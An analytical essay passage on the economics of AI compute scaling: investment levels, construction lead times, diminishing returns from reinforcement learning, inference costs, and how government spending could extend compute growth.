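By 2031 four companies would be spending nearly as large a share of GDP as the US government spent on defence in 1944. If all the spending from 2026 to 2028 went into AI at $50 billion per gigawatt, the companies would add about 80 gigawatts. At the present rent, customers would have to pay $0.8–1.1 trillion a year for this capacity alone.

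Rising spending accounts for more than half of the growth in compute. If spending levelled off, compute would grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, which Berg and Ho assume improves about 1.3-fold a year.

The timing of the slowdown is much less certain. In 2022 CSET wrote that the growth of training compute "cannot be sustained for long" and might already have begun to slow. Spending has multiplied since then. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI found that training compute would likely stay on trend until 2030, with investment as the largest uncertainty. On that trend, the cluster for the largest model of 2030 would cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of US GDP. In one economic model the report cites, a large enough training run can automate all work, so it is worthwhile to invest more than a tenth of world GDP. The limit therefore depends partly on what investors believe AI will be able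 to do.

Longer lead times could slow spending even if investors remain hopeful. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that investors prefer to expand in steps and check the returns before they pay for the next one. Larger steps take longer. A company can rent $30 million worth of chips almost at once, but a large data centre takes one to three years, and a compute investment of about $300 billion requires new fabs, which take four to five years. As a rough rule, each tenfold increase in compute adds a year to the wait. OpenAI's stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year in mid-2025, which would give it a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. The longer waits would delay that to about 2035.

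Investors have waited less than this argument assumes. By November 2026 Anthropic had signed $900.9 billion in commitments without waiting to see the returns on each step. Fabs and power stations still take just as long to build, and a few bad quarters could make investors cautious again. According to the essay, an "AI Manhattan Project" could shorten the waits by paying for everything up front, but there is little evidence of how much time this would save.

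Toby Ord thinks scaling will also become less rewarding for technical reasons. AI companies have recently gained a lot from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason for longer before they answer. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared the two using OpenAI's published test results and found that matching the gain from 100 times as much reasoning typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Companies could afford such increases while they were starting from almost nothing, but he expects them to become impractical soon. Most further gains would then have to come from longer reasoning, which costs money every time somebody uses the model.

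In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, a forum discussion from February 2026, one participant expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He thought developers could still increase the compute used for reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched the first stage of training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. Large amounts of new compute were also about to arrive. He added that reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check, so progress on tests may look better than progress elsewhere.

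The replies mostly concern cost. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* mainly objects that the price of any given level of ability falls quickly, so the cost burden of longer reasoning may not last. Elsewhere, Epoch AI has estimated that this price falls between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, depending on the task. Epoch AI also considers Ord's data on reinforcement learning limited, and thinks developers have probably become much more efficient at it since the models he studied.

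Redwood Research compared the cost of AI systems and people doing the same tasks. As new models managed longer tasks, AI's cost relative to a human's did not rise. Even when Redwood counted only tasks that the AI completed for 1/32 of the human cost, task length still doubled about every three months. This is good evidence against the idea that users will soon be unable to afford the newest models. It does not show whether another tenfold increase in training would be worth the money, which matters more for capital spending. Ord's forecast covers 2027 and later, so progress in 2026 does not refute it.

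If private spending levelled off at about $1.2 trillion a year, a public programme could keep the total growing for a while. At 1.7-fold yearly growth, the Apollo budget would cover about four months of further growth and the defence budget about 14 months. After that, the government would have to raise its budget every year to avoid the slowdown.

Public money would achieve more if private spending fell. Suppose private spending dropped from $1.2 trillion to $0.8 trillion but the fabs kept their capacity. The Apollo budget would then raise total purchases by 30%, buying mostly chips that no one else would have bought, at prices close to the old ones. If it continued until most chips in use had been made during the programme, and compute would otherwise have grown 1.3-fold a year, the world would be about a year ahead. During a boom, the same budget would gain only a month or two. Spending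 $400 billion of the $1 trillion defence budget could return the fabs to full output, for a lead of about a year and a half. The remaining $600 billion would add little.

A legislature might not agree to buy AI chips just after investors had lost faith in them. It could avoid having to decide during a slump by signing commitments beforehand to buy chips at a guaranteed price somewhat below the market price.
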